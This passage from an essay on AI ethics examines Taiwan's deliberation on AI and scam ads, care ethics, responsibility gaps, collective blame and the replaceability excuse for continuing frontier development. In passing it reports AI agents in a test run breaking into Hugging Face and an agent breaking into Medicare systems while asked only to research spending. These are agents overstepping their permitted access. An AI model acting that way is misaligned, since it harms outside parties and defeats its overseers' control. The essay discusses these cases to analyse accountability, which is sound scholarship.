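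### The Taiwanese deliberation

Tang's main evidence for Civic AI comes from Taiwan, where scammers had flooded the internet with advertisements that used deepfakes of famous people. In the Oxford speech, Tang said that a lottery had chosen 447 people to mirror the population, and that 85% of them endorsed a core package of remedies while the rest could live with it. Within a year, such advertisements had fallen by 94%, which Tang attributed to giving people a voice rather than to building a smarter filter.

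*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, confirms the number of participants and dates the deliberation to 23 March 2024. Its subject was broader than scams. Participants discussed whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely, and how platforms should use AI against false information.

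The fullest account is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, a response rate below 1%. The organisers selected respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and also recruited some digital professionals. The participants met online for one afternoon in 44 groups, with briefing materials that gave arguments on both sides. Each group put forward questions for a panel of experts. In all, 436 people completed surveys before and after.

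Tang has said elsewhere that the participants also mirrored Taiwan's population in education, but the ministry's figures do not support this. About 88% had a college or graduate degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work.

The 85% is also less straightforward than it sounds. The ministry reports no vote on a package, only answers to separate questions.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
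|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards until they are corrected | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

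Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) gives the figure of about 85% for support of stronger self-regulation by platforms. Tang has described the package as including full liability for platforms and slower connections to their videos, but the published survey results include neither proposal. Support for most of the proposals was high before the discussion and slipped afterwards, so the discussion seems to have made people more cautious.

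The first two rows are hard to read as an allocation of responsibility, because at least 71% of the participants must have agreed both that platforms had primary responsibility and that the government did. They clearly wanted somebody to act but did not settle who should act first.

The 94% fall is plausible for one type of advertisement. According to the Taipei Times, the ministry announced in June 2025 that fake celebrity advertisements had dropped from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000. That would be a fall of about 97%. But the ministry credited AI scanning, which sounds very much like the smarter filter that Tang said was not the reason.

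Broader counts improved less. Taiwan's National Police Agency (2024) said that police had reported 46,517 investment scam advertisements to Meta in the second quarter of 2024. The Taipei Times reported that Meta removed 26,074 scam advertisements in the second quarter of 2025. That is 44% fewer, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Chen (2025) found that the financial regulator's count of scam reports involving Meta and Google rose by 7.1% in the first five months of 2025. Some of that rise may have come from people getting better at recognising scams.

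It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the deliberation, because Taiwan was taking other measures against scams. Police had been asking platforms to take down scam advertisements since June 2023. A new fraud law took effect on 31 July 2024, and in another talk Tang linked the 94% fall to that law. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that financial losses from online scams halved in the first year of a wider government campaign. The deliberation may have made a strict law easier to pass, and the ministry did connect its results to the draft law, but nobody has separated the deliberation's effect from that of the other measures.

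Enforcing the law was harder than passing it. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*, the ministry had fined Meta a total of NT$18.5 million (about US$600,000) by autumn 2025. Some of the trouble was clerical. Meta explained that Taipei's city government had sent it the addresses of fraudulent advertisements on paper, and that whoever typed them in confused the number 1 with the letter l.

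The law also seems to have moved some of the harm abroad. Awesome Capital (2025) quotes Reuters' finding that when Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta showed that advertiser's ads more often to users elsewhere. An internal document from March 2025 acknowledged that the harm would move with the ads.

### Strangers, future people and unwanted care

Critics of care ethics would not be surprised that Taiwan's efforts helped Taiwanese people but left others worse off. People care most about those close to them, and an ethics based on care may approve of this. Noddings largely accepted this in 1984, when she argued that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa because she could not complete a caring relationship with them without abandoning people she already had to care for.

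Tronto replies that taking care of one's own is a "pass", an excuse from wider responsibilities to care. On her view, a person's need is just as great when the people who could meet it live far away or feel nothing for her. A care ethicist can therefore insist that Meta verify advertisers everywhere, since its own system sent the advertisements to the other countries. The argument is weaker against Taiwan's government, because Tronto's democracy allocates care within a political community, and people who see the rejected advertisements in other countries have no say in that allocation. To explain why Taiwan should at least warn the other governments, Tronto would need an argument like Goodin's that vulnerability creates duties across borders.

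Rare catastrophes are harder for care ethicists, who rely on noticing needs and learning from the people who receive care. Nobody can learn from the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened, and people who haven't been born can't complain. A care ethicist can answer that ordinary care often involves planning ahead. Firefighters train for fires that may never start, and parents vaccinate children against diseases they have never seen. Fisher and Tronto's definition of care also includes continuing the world, which would be pointless if only the present mattered. When feedback is impossible, drills can partly replace it, and an official could speak for future people when a government divides up the work.

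That answers the charge that care ethicists must ignore such risks, but it leaves open how much to spend on them. Suppose a health ministry can either hire nurses now or pay for a backup in case every hospital loses its AI systems at once. Care ethicists can insist that someone prepare for the failure and that patients have a say. But to choose between the two, the ministry would also need an estimate of how likely the failure is and a view on how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against certain help for a few people, and care ethics provides neither.

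People can also use the language of care to control others. Tronto herself warned that colonial powers described what they did as care, a point Tang acknowledged at Oxford. A developer that believes its model is good for patients might see their objections as ignorance to overcome. The care-receiving phase is supposed to prevent this, because recipients judge whether the care has worked. But whoever runs a consultation can shape it by choosing the questions. In Taiwan, three of the four topics concerned *how* large platforms should use AI, which made it harder for participants to say that platforms should not use it.

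So recipients need to be able to refuse as well as comment. A patient who does not want a model to summarise her notes should be able to have a nurse do it, even if her doctors think the model does it better. She would have little real choice in the hospital where the staff had stopped writing summaries two years earlier, which is another reason for staff to work an occasional shift without the model.

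## Whether anyone is responsible when many hands act

Suppose one of the model's summaries leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and she dies after a nurse gives her the drug. The nurse had read the summary, as her managers had told her to. The managers had bought the product after the hospital's doctors tested it on several hundred records without finding this mistake. Hundreds of people at the developer had worked on the model, but none could have predicted what it would write about this patient. The patient's family want somebody to answer for her death, but everyone they approach has a fairly good excuse.

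Sceptics about responsibility for AI expect many families to end up in this position. They accept that people caused the death, but argue that each of these people fails at least one of the usual conditions for blame, which are control, knowledge, and either bad intentions or carelessness. The sceptics draw mainly on Dennis Thompson, Helen Nissenbaum and Andreas Matthias, although only Matthias concluded that sometimes nobody is to blame.

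### Many hands in government

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a work about civil servants and ministers, the political theorist Thompson (1980) described the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of finding anyone to hold responsible when many people each contributed a little. Control is the condition for responsibility that most obviously fails, since an official who drafts one paragraph of a policy does not control the policy. Knowledge can fail too. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observed that people who know about a defect in an organisation may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. OpenAI was in a similar position before the July break-in.

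Thompson thought investigators could often find a responsible person by describing the outcome more narrowly. In 2010 an explosion on a BP drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. It would be hard to name one person who caused all the damage, but easier to find out who neglected the usual precautions in drilling the well. An executive who did not foresee which team would skip which step can still be responsible, because some kinds of fault are so common that any competent executive should guard against them.

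The same approach works for the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack another company, but staff advised in June that the run could go on, and somebody approved restarting the tests in July. Those people can be asked to explain their decisions, and they may have good answers.

Thompson thinks that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as they fairly can, the harm will often be out of proportion to the faults they have found. The mismatch would be even greater if an AI system killed a million people and investigators found only hurried approvals and unread emails. But it is not obvious that blame has to match harm, and some of the blame that seems to be missing may never have been due to anyone. A driver who looks at his phone for two seconds is equally careless whether he hits nobody or kills a family.

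Refusing to name anyone also causes problems. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. Its report instead described a general failure of imagination and information that "was not shared". Thompson objected that nobody could tell from this which offices to redesign. He wants independent investigators to separate individual mistakes from structural defects. Organisations would then appoint named people to watch for such defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the task. OpenAI's new rules on who can stop a run are a step in this direction.

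### The excuses that computers supply

Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and described three other barriers to holding people accountable. She, Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues later updated the list for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

When many people help build a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. This has become harder because a small company may now build its product on a model that hundreds of people trained elsewhere. Programmers also treat some bugs as inevitable, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, the developer can say this was one of the expected errors. If it proves much less accurate than promised,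 the developer may call that a bug too, even when the real cause was negligence.

People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. The last barrier is that software companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for it in their terms of service, so a victim may know exactly who is at fault and still get no answer from them.

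Intention is the condition most in doubt here, since nobody means to write a bug and, on Nissenbaum's view, a computer cannot intend anything. But people can be careless without intending harm, and Nissenbaum complained that computing obscures blame, not that it abolishes it. Which bugs count as inevitable also changes over time. Once programmers have a good tool for finding an error, leaving it in looks like negligence. Cooper and colleagues likewise think people can solve the technical problem of tracing a harm back through borrowed models.

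If the developer's tests had shown that one summary in every thousand omits an allergy, the patient's family could point out that although her death resulted from an expected error, somebody decided that this error rate was acceptable.

### Machines that their makers cannot predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias went further than Thompson or Nissenbaum and argued that machines that learn will produce more and more *responsibility gaps*, which are harms for which blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

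He began with ordinary objects. If a woman uses a candle properly and burns down her house, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because the maker did not lead her to expect that. An operator learns from a machine's manual what the machine will do, just as people know what candles do, and this knowledge gives her control over it.

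No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagined a lift that tracks the traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten the average wait. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. He has done nothing wrong. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias made similar arguments about a Mars rover that drives into a hole and a robot dog that injures a child after learning to gallop to save its battery.

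The knowledge condition for responsibility fails first, and the control condition fails with it. The argument also applies to many models that stop learning before release. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, so its makers have to infer most of its behaviour from tests. Researchers can now interpret some of those numbers, but not well enough to predict everything a model will do.

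Matthias made two concessions in footnotes that weaken his conclusion. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without proper warnings, and that a society may knowingly adopt a risky technology because it expects the benefits to be greater. People make and control both decisions in advance, so they can be to blame for them, like the people who light a bonfire in a high wind. Similarly, the hospital's developer could not have known which summary would omit an allergy, but anyone who tests such a system should expect it to omit something important eventually.

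In the remaining cases, the developer took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. It is doubtful that anyone deserves blame in these cases. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that when a storm destroys a house despite reasonable precautions, the owner may want someone to blame, but philosophers agree that expecting a culprit would be unreasonable. A responsibility gap exists only if there is good reason to think that somebody should answer for the harm.

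Da Silva reports a test by Johannes Himmelreich for telling the two apart. There is a gap if something with at least a minimal ability to act does harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. OpenAI's agents could pursue a goal, and a human who broke into Hugging Face would certainly have been responsible. Whether there was a gap therefore depends on whether anyone else was responsible, and people at OpenAI had received several warnings. The Medicare break-in in June comes closer to a gap, because OpenAI had only asked its agent to research medical spending, though even then the first warning signs were about three weeks old.

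Victims may lack more than someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four gaps: there may be no one to blame, people may be unable to explain what they did with a machine, the public may be unable to get reasons for a decision, and engineers may not understand what they are answerable for. The developer could close some of these gaps by explaining to the family how the summary went wrong. Da Silva is right that an explanation would not be enough if the family were also owed redress.

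### The organisation as the culprit

On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company's checking and management were extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish in proportion to the disaster. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the case, which Da Silva retells, to argue that some of the blame belongs to the company itself.

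Only some groups can bear blame in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter French looked for three features: procedures for choosing a course of action on rational grounds, stricter standards of conduct for members than society at large enforces, and defined roles that give people particular powers. A frontier developer has all three. The engineers who signed July's open letter had none, so French would treat them as a collection of individuals. Held, however, thought that even an unorganised group can be at fault for failing to organise.

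Christian List and Pettit set out their own conditions in *Group Agency* (2011). To be an agent, a group needs something like beliefs about the world and goals, and the ability to act on both. To deserve blame, it must also face a grave matter, fully understand its guilt and give its full consent. The wording resembles Catholic teaching on mortal sin, but the conditions are close to those the sceptics use for individuals.

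Running agents trained to attack software was a serious enough matter. It is harder to decide what OpenAI knew, because one team saw the signs in May and another handled the alert in July. If a company knows only what reaches its decision-makers, OpenAI did not know. But a company is also in charge of what reaches them, and this may be the best reason to blame it as a whole. Each team could have done its own job reasonably well while the company still lacked a way to connect what they knew.

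The condition of consent, or control, has attracted the most criticism. A company acts only when people act for it, so it is unclear what control the company could have beyond theirs. List and Pettit answer that control can exist at both levels. A company's targets may make it almost certain that somebody will restart a delayed test, while a particular employee is the one who restarts it. List and Pettit do not explain what control is, because they think it is just as puzzling for individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as unsatisfying, but notes later attempts to explain control. Kenneth Silver, for instance, thinks a group has control if it is sensitive to reasons and can act on them. OpenAI seems to have met that standard when it rewrote its rules on alarms after the break-in.

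### A release that most directors oppose

List and Pettit's best argument that a group can differ from its members comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company's rules let its board release a model only if the model is safe enough and lawful. The three directors disagree.

| | Safe enough? | Lawful? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
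| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each director's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. If the directors vote separately on safety and lawfulness and then apply the rule, the board releases a model that two of the three want to hold back. If they vote only on the release, the board holds the model back but cannot give a reason that a majority accepts, because one majority thinks the model is safe and another thinks it is lawful.

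If the model also had to be secure against theft, each director could object on a different ground. All three would then oppose the release, but if they voted on each requirement separately, every requirement would pass 2–1 and the release would be approved.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Requiring unanimity prevents contradictions, but it would leave this board with no view on anything. A board that wants to act on consistent reasons must therefore sometimes take a position that most of its members reject.

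Suppose the board votes separately and releases the model, which does serious damage. The board is easy to blame because it controlled the release, its own discussion had raised doubts about safety and the law, and it could have used a different procedure. The individual directors are harder to blame, since A may have studied the evidence carefully, and B and C can say they opposed the release. Da Silva describes a similar example of Pettit's, in which a workers' committee imposes a pay cut that every member would have rejected, and employees who feel wronged can find no individual to complain about.

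But the directors' excuses are weaker than they look. If the damage shows that the model was unsafe, A and B were wrong about safety, and it is fair to ask how carefully they had checked. C was right, but he sat on a board that was about to release a model he considered dangerous. He could have called for a final vote on the release, which he and B would have won. Somebody also decided to put the questions to the board separately, and a chair who did that to get the model released would deserve more blame than A, B or C.

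People have better excuses in a large company where a safety team answers one question and the lawyers answer the other, because nobody may notice that most of the people involved would have refused. That is a fault in the company's procedure, and whoever has the authority to change the procedure is responsible for fixing it.

### Individualist objections

Some philosophers reject blame for groups altogether. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it makes people guilty of what others have done. Jan Narveson argued that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, so calling a company guilty is at best a metaphor.

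Lewis's objection counts against punishing all of a company's staff, but blaming the company can be a way to avoid blaming uninvolved staff, such as a receptionist. Penalties are harder to justify because they seldom affect only the company. If a fine forces a developer to dismiss people, some of them will have had nothing to do with the decision. Thompson makes this point against those who would hold only organisations responsible, though he accepts that fining organisations is sometimes necessary.

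Ludwig (2019), a more recent individualist, argues in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* that groups are never agents. When people say that a court made a ruling, they mean that each judge contributed to it by voting. It follows that all the blame directed at a group must go to its members. Ludwig also has a practical reason for this. Only people can change what a group does, so blame that reaches none of them would change nothing.

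Ludwig then considers how much blame each member deserves. In his main example, ten men beat another man to death, each landing equally powerful blows, and it takes all ten to kill him. If blame depended on causal contribution, each would be responsible for a tenth of a death, and a killer could reduce his guilt by bringing more people. Ludwig concludes that each man is fully responsible, just as if he had acted alone. He extends this conclusion to harms that a group foresees but does not intend.

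Ludwig's argument answers the idea that guilt disappears in a crowd, but its implications for a frontier developer are less clear. The ten men all wanted the death, whereas engineers want a useful product, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has not quite foreseen one. Ludwig also leaves out, for lack of space, the hierarchies and delegated tasks that distinguish a company from a gang. His argument therefore does not show that a junior engineer is as responsible as the chief executive.

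The boardroom is the hardest case for Ludwig. If all three directors opposed a release but approved it through their separate votes, he has to divide the blame for the release among people who did not want it. He could say that they are to blame for keeping a bad procedure. That seems right while those directors are in office, but companies outlast their directors. If everyone who ran a developer in 2026 had left by 2040, victims could still reasonably demand an apology from the company, and the new directors would owe them one without being guilty of anything. Ludwig would have to explain that demand without treating the company as an agent.

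### How blame passes from a group to its members

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out several ways Joel Feinberg described in which a group's responsibility can relate to that of its members. Sometimes a whole group is punished for what a few members did, as when the US Navy cancels shore leave for a ship's enlisted crew because several sailors misbehaved. Similarly, shareholders lose money when their company pays compensation, but this does not make them guilty.

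In other cases many people share a fault and only the unlucky ones do harm. Most drunk drivers get home safely. Feinberg thought that a drunk driver who hits somebody is guilty of *more* than the others, but not necessarily a worse person. Similarly, an AI developer that tested its models as carelessly as OpenAI did, but whose agents happened not to break into anything, has no victims to compensate but little reason to think itself better than OpenAI.

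Each member of a group may also contribute to a harm. Feinberg and Larry May would then blame members in proportion to their part in it, and May would also consider how much the group pressured them. Michael Zimmerman, like Ludwig, would blame each in full. He imagines people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, and sees no reason why adding another person should make the others less guilty. Proportional blame fits a company better, because a director and an intern do not contribute equally. But the proportion should depend on what each person knew and could have changed. If it depended on hours worked, a chief executive who approved a dangerous release in five minutes would escape almost all the blame.

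Finally, a group can have a fault that no single member has. The ferry company's sloppiness may have been an example, since many people there could each have been slightly lax without anyone choosing to run ships dangerously. French thinks such blame stays with the organisation. Thompson would still appoint someone to fix the problem, so that a specific person is responsible for the next failure.

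### Whether collective responsibility fills the gap in AI

In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Isaac Taylor concluded that when no individual can fill the responsibility gap, groups can do so only to a limited extent. Some accounts of collective responsibility do not apply to the use of AI. Others may apply, but the responsibility they identify does not remove the problems that make a gap troubling. The patient's family, for example, might learn that the developer and the hospital were jointly responsible and still feel that nobody has owned up to the mistake.

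Wood (2024) replied that people should not exaggerate the problem, at least in war. He argued that however autonomous a weapon is, some human will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying it and for what follows. This argument is convincing for armies, which put a commander in charge of each operation. It also fits the July test, which somebody at OpenAI had to approve. It fits the hospital less well, because the managers chose to buy the model but nobody decided that nurses should stop writing their own summaries. That happened gradually, and the person who signed the contract may have expected the nurses to keep checking.

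*Uncovering the gap*, a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, denies that AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap. It argues that, depending on what one takes an AI system's agency to be, either the gap for individuals is just the problem of many hands, or people must accept that collectives can be responsible agents.

Much of what happens at a large developer looks like the problem of many hands, and Thompson's remedies apply to it. But even if Matthias's robot dog had had only one maker and one owner, neither could have predicted the gallop. The problem of many hands therefore doesn't explain the whole responsibility gap. Dealing with unpredictable behavior would take better tests and more caution, because giving everyone a clear role does not make a machine easier to predict.

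### Whether an AI system could be responsible

List (2021) extends his work on groups to AI in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*. He points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human, pursue goals and can affect society. He tentatively suggests that if a company can be a responsible agent, then under certain conditions an AI system could be one too. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if their designers had made them able to function as moral agents or if an arrangement existed to transfer liability to someone else.

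The comparison is a problem for people who blame companies but reject blaming a machine. A common objection is that machines are not conscious, but Matthew Baddorf has argued that groups such as companies also lack consciousness and so cannot be responsible. Anyone who thinks a company can be guilty without being conscious needs a different reason for excluding AI.

A better reason to hold a company responsible, rather than a model, is that the company can pay compensation out of its own money and replace its leaders, whereas a present-day model owns nothing. A company can also reform itself, as OpenAI promised to do, but a model normally depends on its developer to retrain it. An AI system that kept its own funds and could understand and act on criticism would be a more plausible candidate for responsibility. List does not claim that such systems existed when he wrote.

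Even if an AI system were responsible for a decision, that would not clear the people who made the system. List and Pettit think that a company and its managers can be to blame for the same decision, and the same would be true of a model and its developer. The danger is that companies would use the idea of AI responsibility as an excuse long before any system met List's conditions. An apology from the model would mean very little to the patient's family if the developer kept selling the model unchanged.

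## Whether it excuses a company that a rival would do the same

A developer can admit that its leaders knew the risks and still claim that stopping would have helped nobody, because a less careful rival would have taken the lead and exposed the public to the same danger or a worse one. Arms dealers have long used this *replaceability argument*, which excuses an act on the ground that someone else would have done it anyway.

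### The argument as developers make it

Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

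The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. But Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation in which developers use the replaceability argument.

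The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use the argument without scrutiny. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's risk report. The report must also include what Anthropic knows about its competitors' safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, because people who already want to continue will find the argument convenient.

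Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He still held that refusing to build AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he now thought that building it carefully also meant building it more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The break-in at Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

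He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these.

### Whether the rival would really be as fast and less careful

The argument depends on claims about rivals, some of which are doubtful. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, a leader that stopped for good would delay the most advanced models by only a few months. But Amodei also thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he should see some value in a delay of a few months.

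A leading company may also speed up its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the benefits outweigh this because a leading company can start what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its safety practices. As evidence, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

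Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competitors copy the race to build superintelligence as well as the safety practices. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei's recruitment story is believable, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much Anthropic's models have sped up everyone else, and without one nobody can tell whether the company's lead has made the public safer.

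A developer's claim that it is more careful than its rivals is even harder to check. Every developer can make this claim, but they cannot all be right.

### Acts that make no difference alone

Suppose the developer is right that a rival would do the same harm. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do it if he refused.

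One reply to the excuse that someone else would do the same is that people should refuse to take part in wrongdoing whatever happens. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might rule the world, but not through him. The reply did not satisfy Glover, because someone who followed it strictly would refuse even if refusing made things worse for everyone else. He therefore took the excuse seriously, but he thought people were too quick to assume that their acts made no difference. For example, a scientist who refuses may encourage others to refuse.

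He also described a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit steals one bowl. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he hurt nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it.

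Developers' shortcuts could add up in the same way. If every developer cut a week from its testing because the others had, each might raise the risk by too little to measure, yet the whole industry would be testing less. Glover's principle doesn't apply to a disaster that any one developer could cause by itself, because there are no small portions of harm to add up.

Derek Parfit addresses that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. In his view, the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

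Another of Parfit's cases is more helpful to developers. Someone has poisoned a man, who will soon die in pain. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by killing the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. She does it because he is about to die anyway. Parfit thought she acted rightly. She would not have killed the man if the poisoner had not poisoned him, so the poisoner alone harmed him.

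A careful developer might see itself as the second person, building dangerous models only because others already do and saving people whom a careless leader would have put at risk. This is the best version of the replaceability argument, but it works only if the developer would stop if the others did. If two developers each build only because the other does, either could end the race by stopping first, so neither can say that stopping would be pointless unless it doubts that the other would follow.

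Developers rarely know for certain what a rival will do, and Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. If a pause had one chance in a thousand of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people, it would save a thousand lives on average. "It probably won't make a difference" is a poor reason not to pause if so many lives are at stake.

### Measuring a share of responsibility

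In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility when an outcome does not depend on one person alone. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on you. If that number is *k*, your *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1). If you did nothing to cause the outcome, your degree of responsibility is zero.

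| Case | What would have to change first | *k* | Degree for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board of 11 approves a release 11–0 | Five other directors switch sides, making it 6–5 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| The board approves it 6–5 | Nothing | 0 | 1 for each of the six in favour | 6 |
| Five developers each do something that would cause the disaster by itself | The other four hold back | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |

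If one director changes her mind in the unanimous vote, the release still passes 10–1. Her vote becomes decisive only once five others have switched. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six directors in favour could have blocked the release alone, so each has a degree of 1.

The totals differ because each number measures how close the outcome came to depending on a particular person, and an outcome can depend fully on several people at once. The five developers' degrees of responsibility add up to 1 only because each could cause the disaster alone. If all five had been needed to cause it, each would have had a degree of 1, and the total would have been 5.

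A person's degree of responsibility doesn't take into account what they knew or intended, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they could expect to have, given what they believed. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

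Even that is not blame in the ordinary sense. If a sixth careless developer joined the five, each developer's responsibility would fall from 1/5 to 1/6, though none of them had become more careful. Ludwig similarly objected to letting a killer reduce his guilt by bringing more people.

Developers usually appeal to a rival that *would* have acted, which none of these cases quite covers. Suppose one developer causes a disaster, and a second was ready to do the same but never did. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the second developer's willingness doesn't reduce the first's responsibility, though joining in would have. They count changes from what actually happened, and because the second developer did nothing, keeping it out requires no change. *k* is therefore 0, and the first developer's degree of responsibility is 1.

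### Two games that look alike

A developer deciding whether to pause has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theorists represent such decisions with payoff tables like those below, in which developers A and B can each pause or continue. Each cell gives A's ranking of the result, then B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
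| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer would most like to continue while the other pauses. If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the outcome where they both pause and get 3 each.

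Promises do not solve this problem, because A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure that B would keep its own. Enforcement can solve it by changing the payoffs. If a regulator imposed a penalty worth two points on any developer that continued, continuing would be worth 2 if the other developer paused and 0 if it did not. Pausing would still be worth 3 and 1 in those two cases, so both would pause.

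If the same companies face this choice repeatedly, each may cooperate so that the others don't stop cooperating next time. But a developer loses that reason to cooperate if it thinks one big lead would put it ahead permanently, as some people expect recursive self-improvement to do.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

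In an *assurance game*, each developer's best outcome is for both to pause. If B pauses, A wants to pause too, since 4 is better than 3. A continues only if it expects B to continue. A credible promise to pause is therefore enough, because a developer that believes its rival will pause has no reason to cheat.

A does not need to be certain that B will pause. Suppose the numbers measure how good each result is as well as ranking them, and A thinks B will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/2. If pausing alone were much worse for A, say −2 instead of 1, *p* would have to be greater than 4/5. Inspectors who can confirm that B has paused could therefore greatly affect A's decision.

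Neither table shows what a developer *ought* to do, because the numbers measure only what is good for the developers, not for anyone else, including the nurse in Melbourne. Two factories that dump waste into a river may be in a prisoner's dilemma. That would explain why they do it, but it wouldn't excuse them to the people who drink the water.

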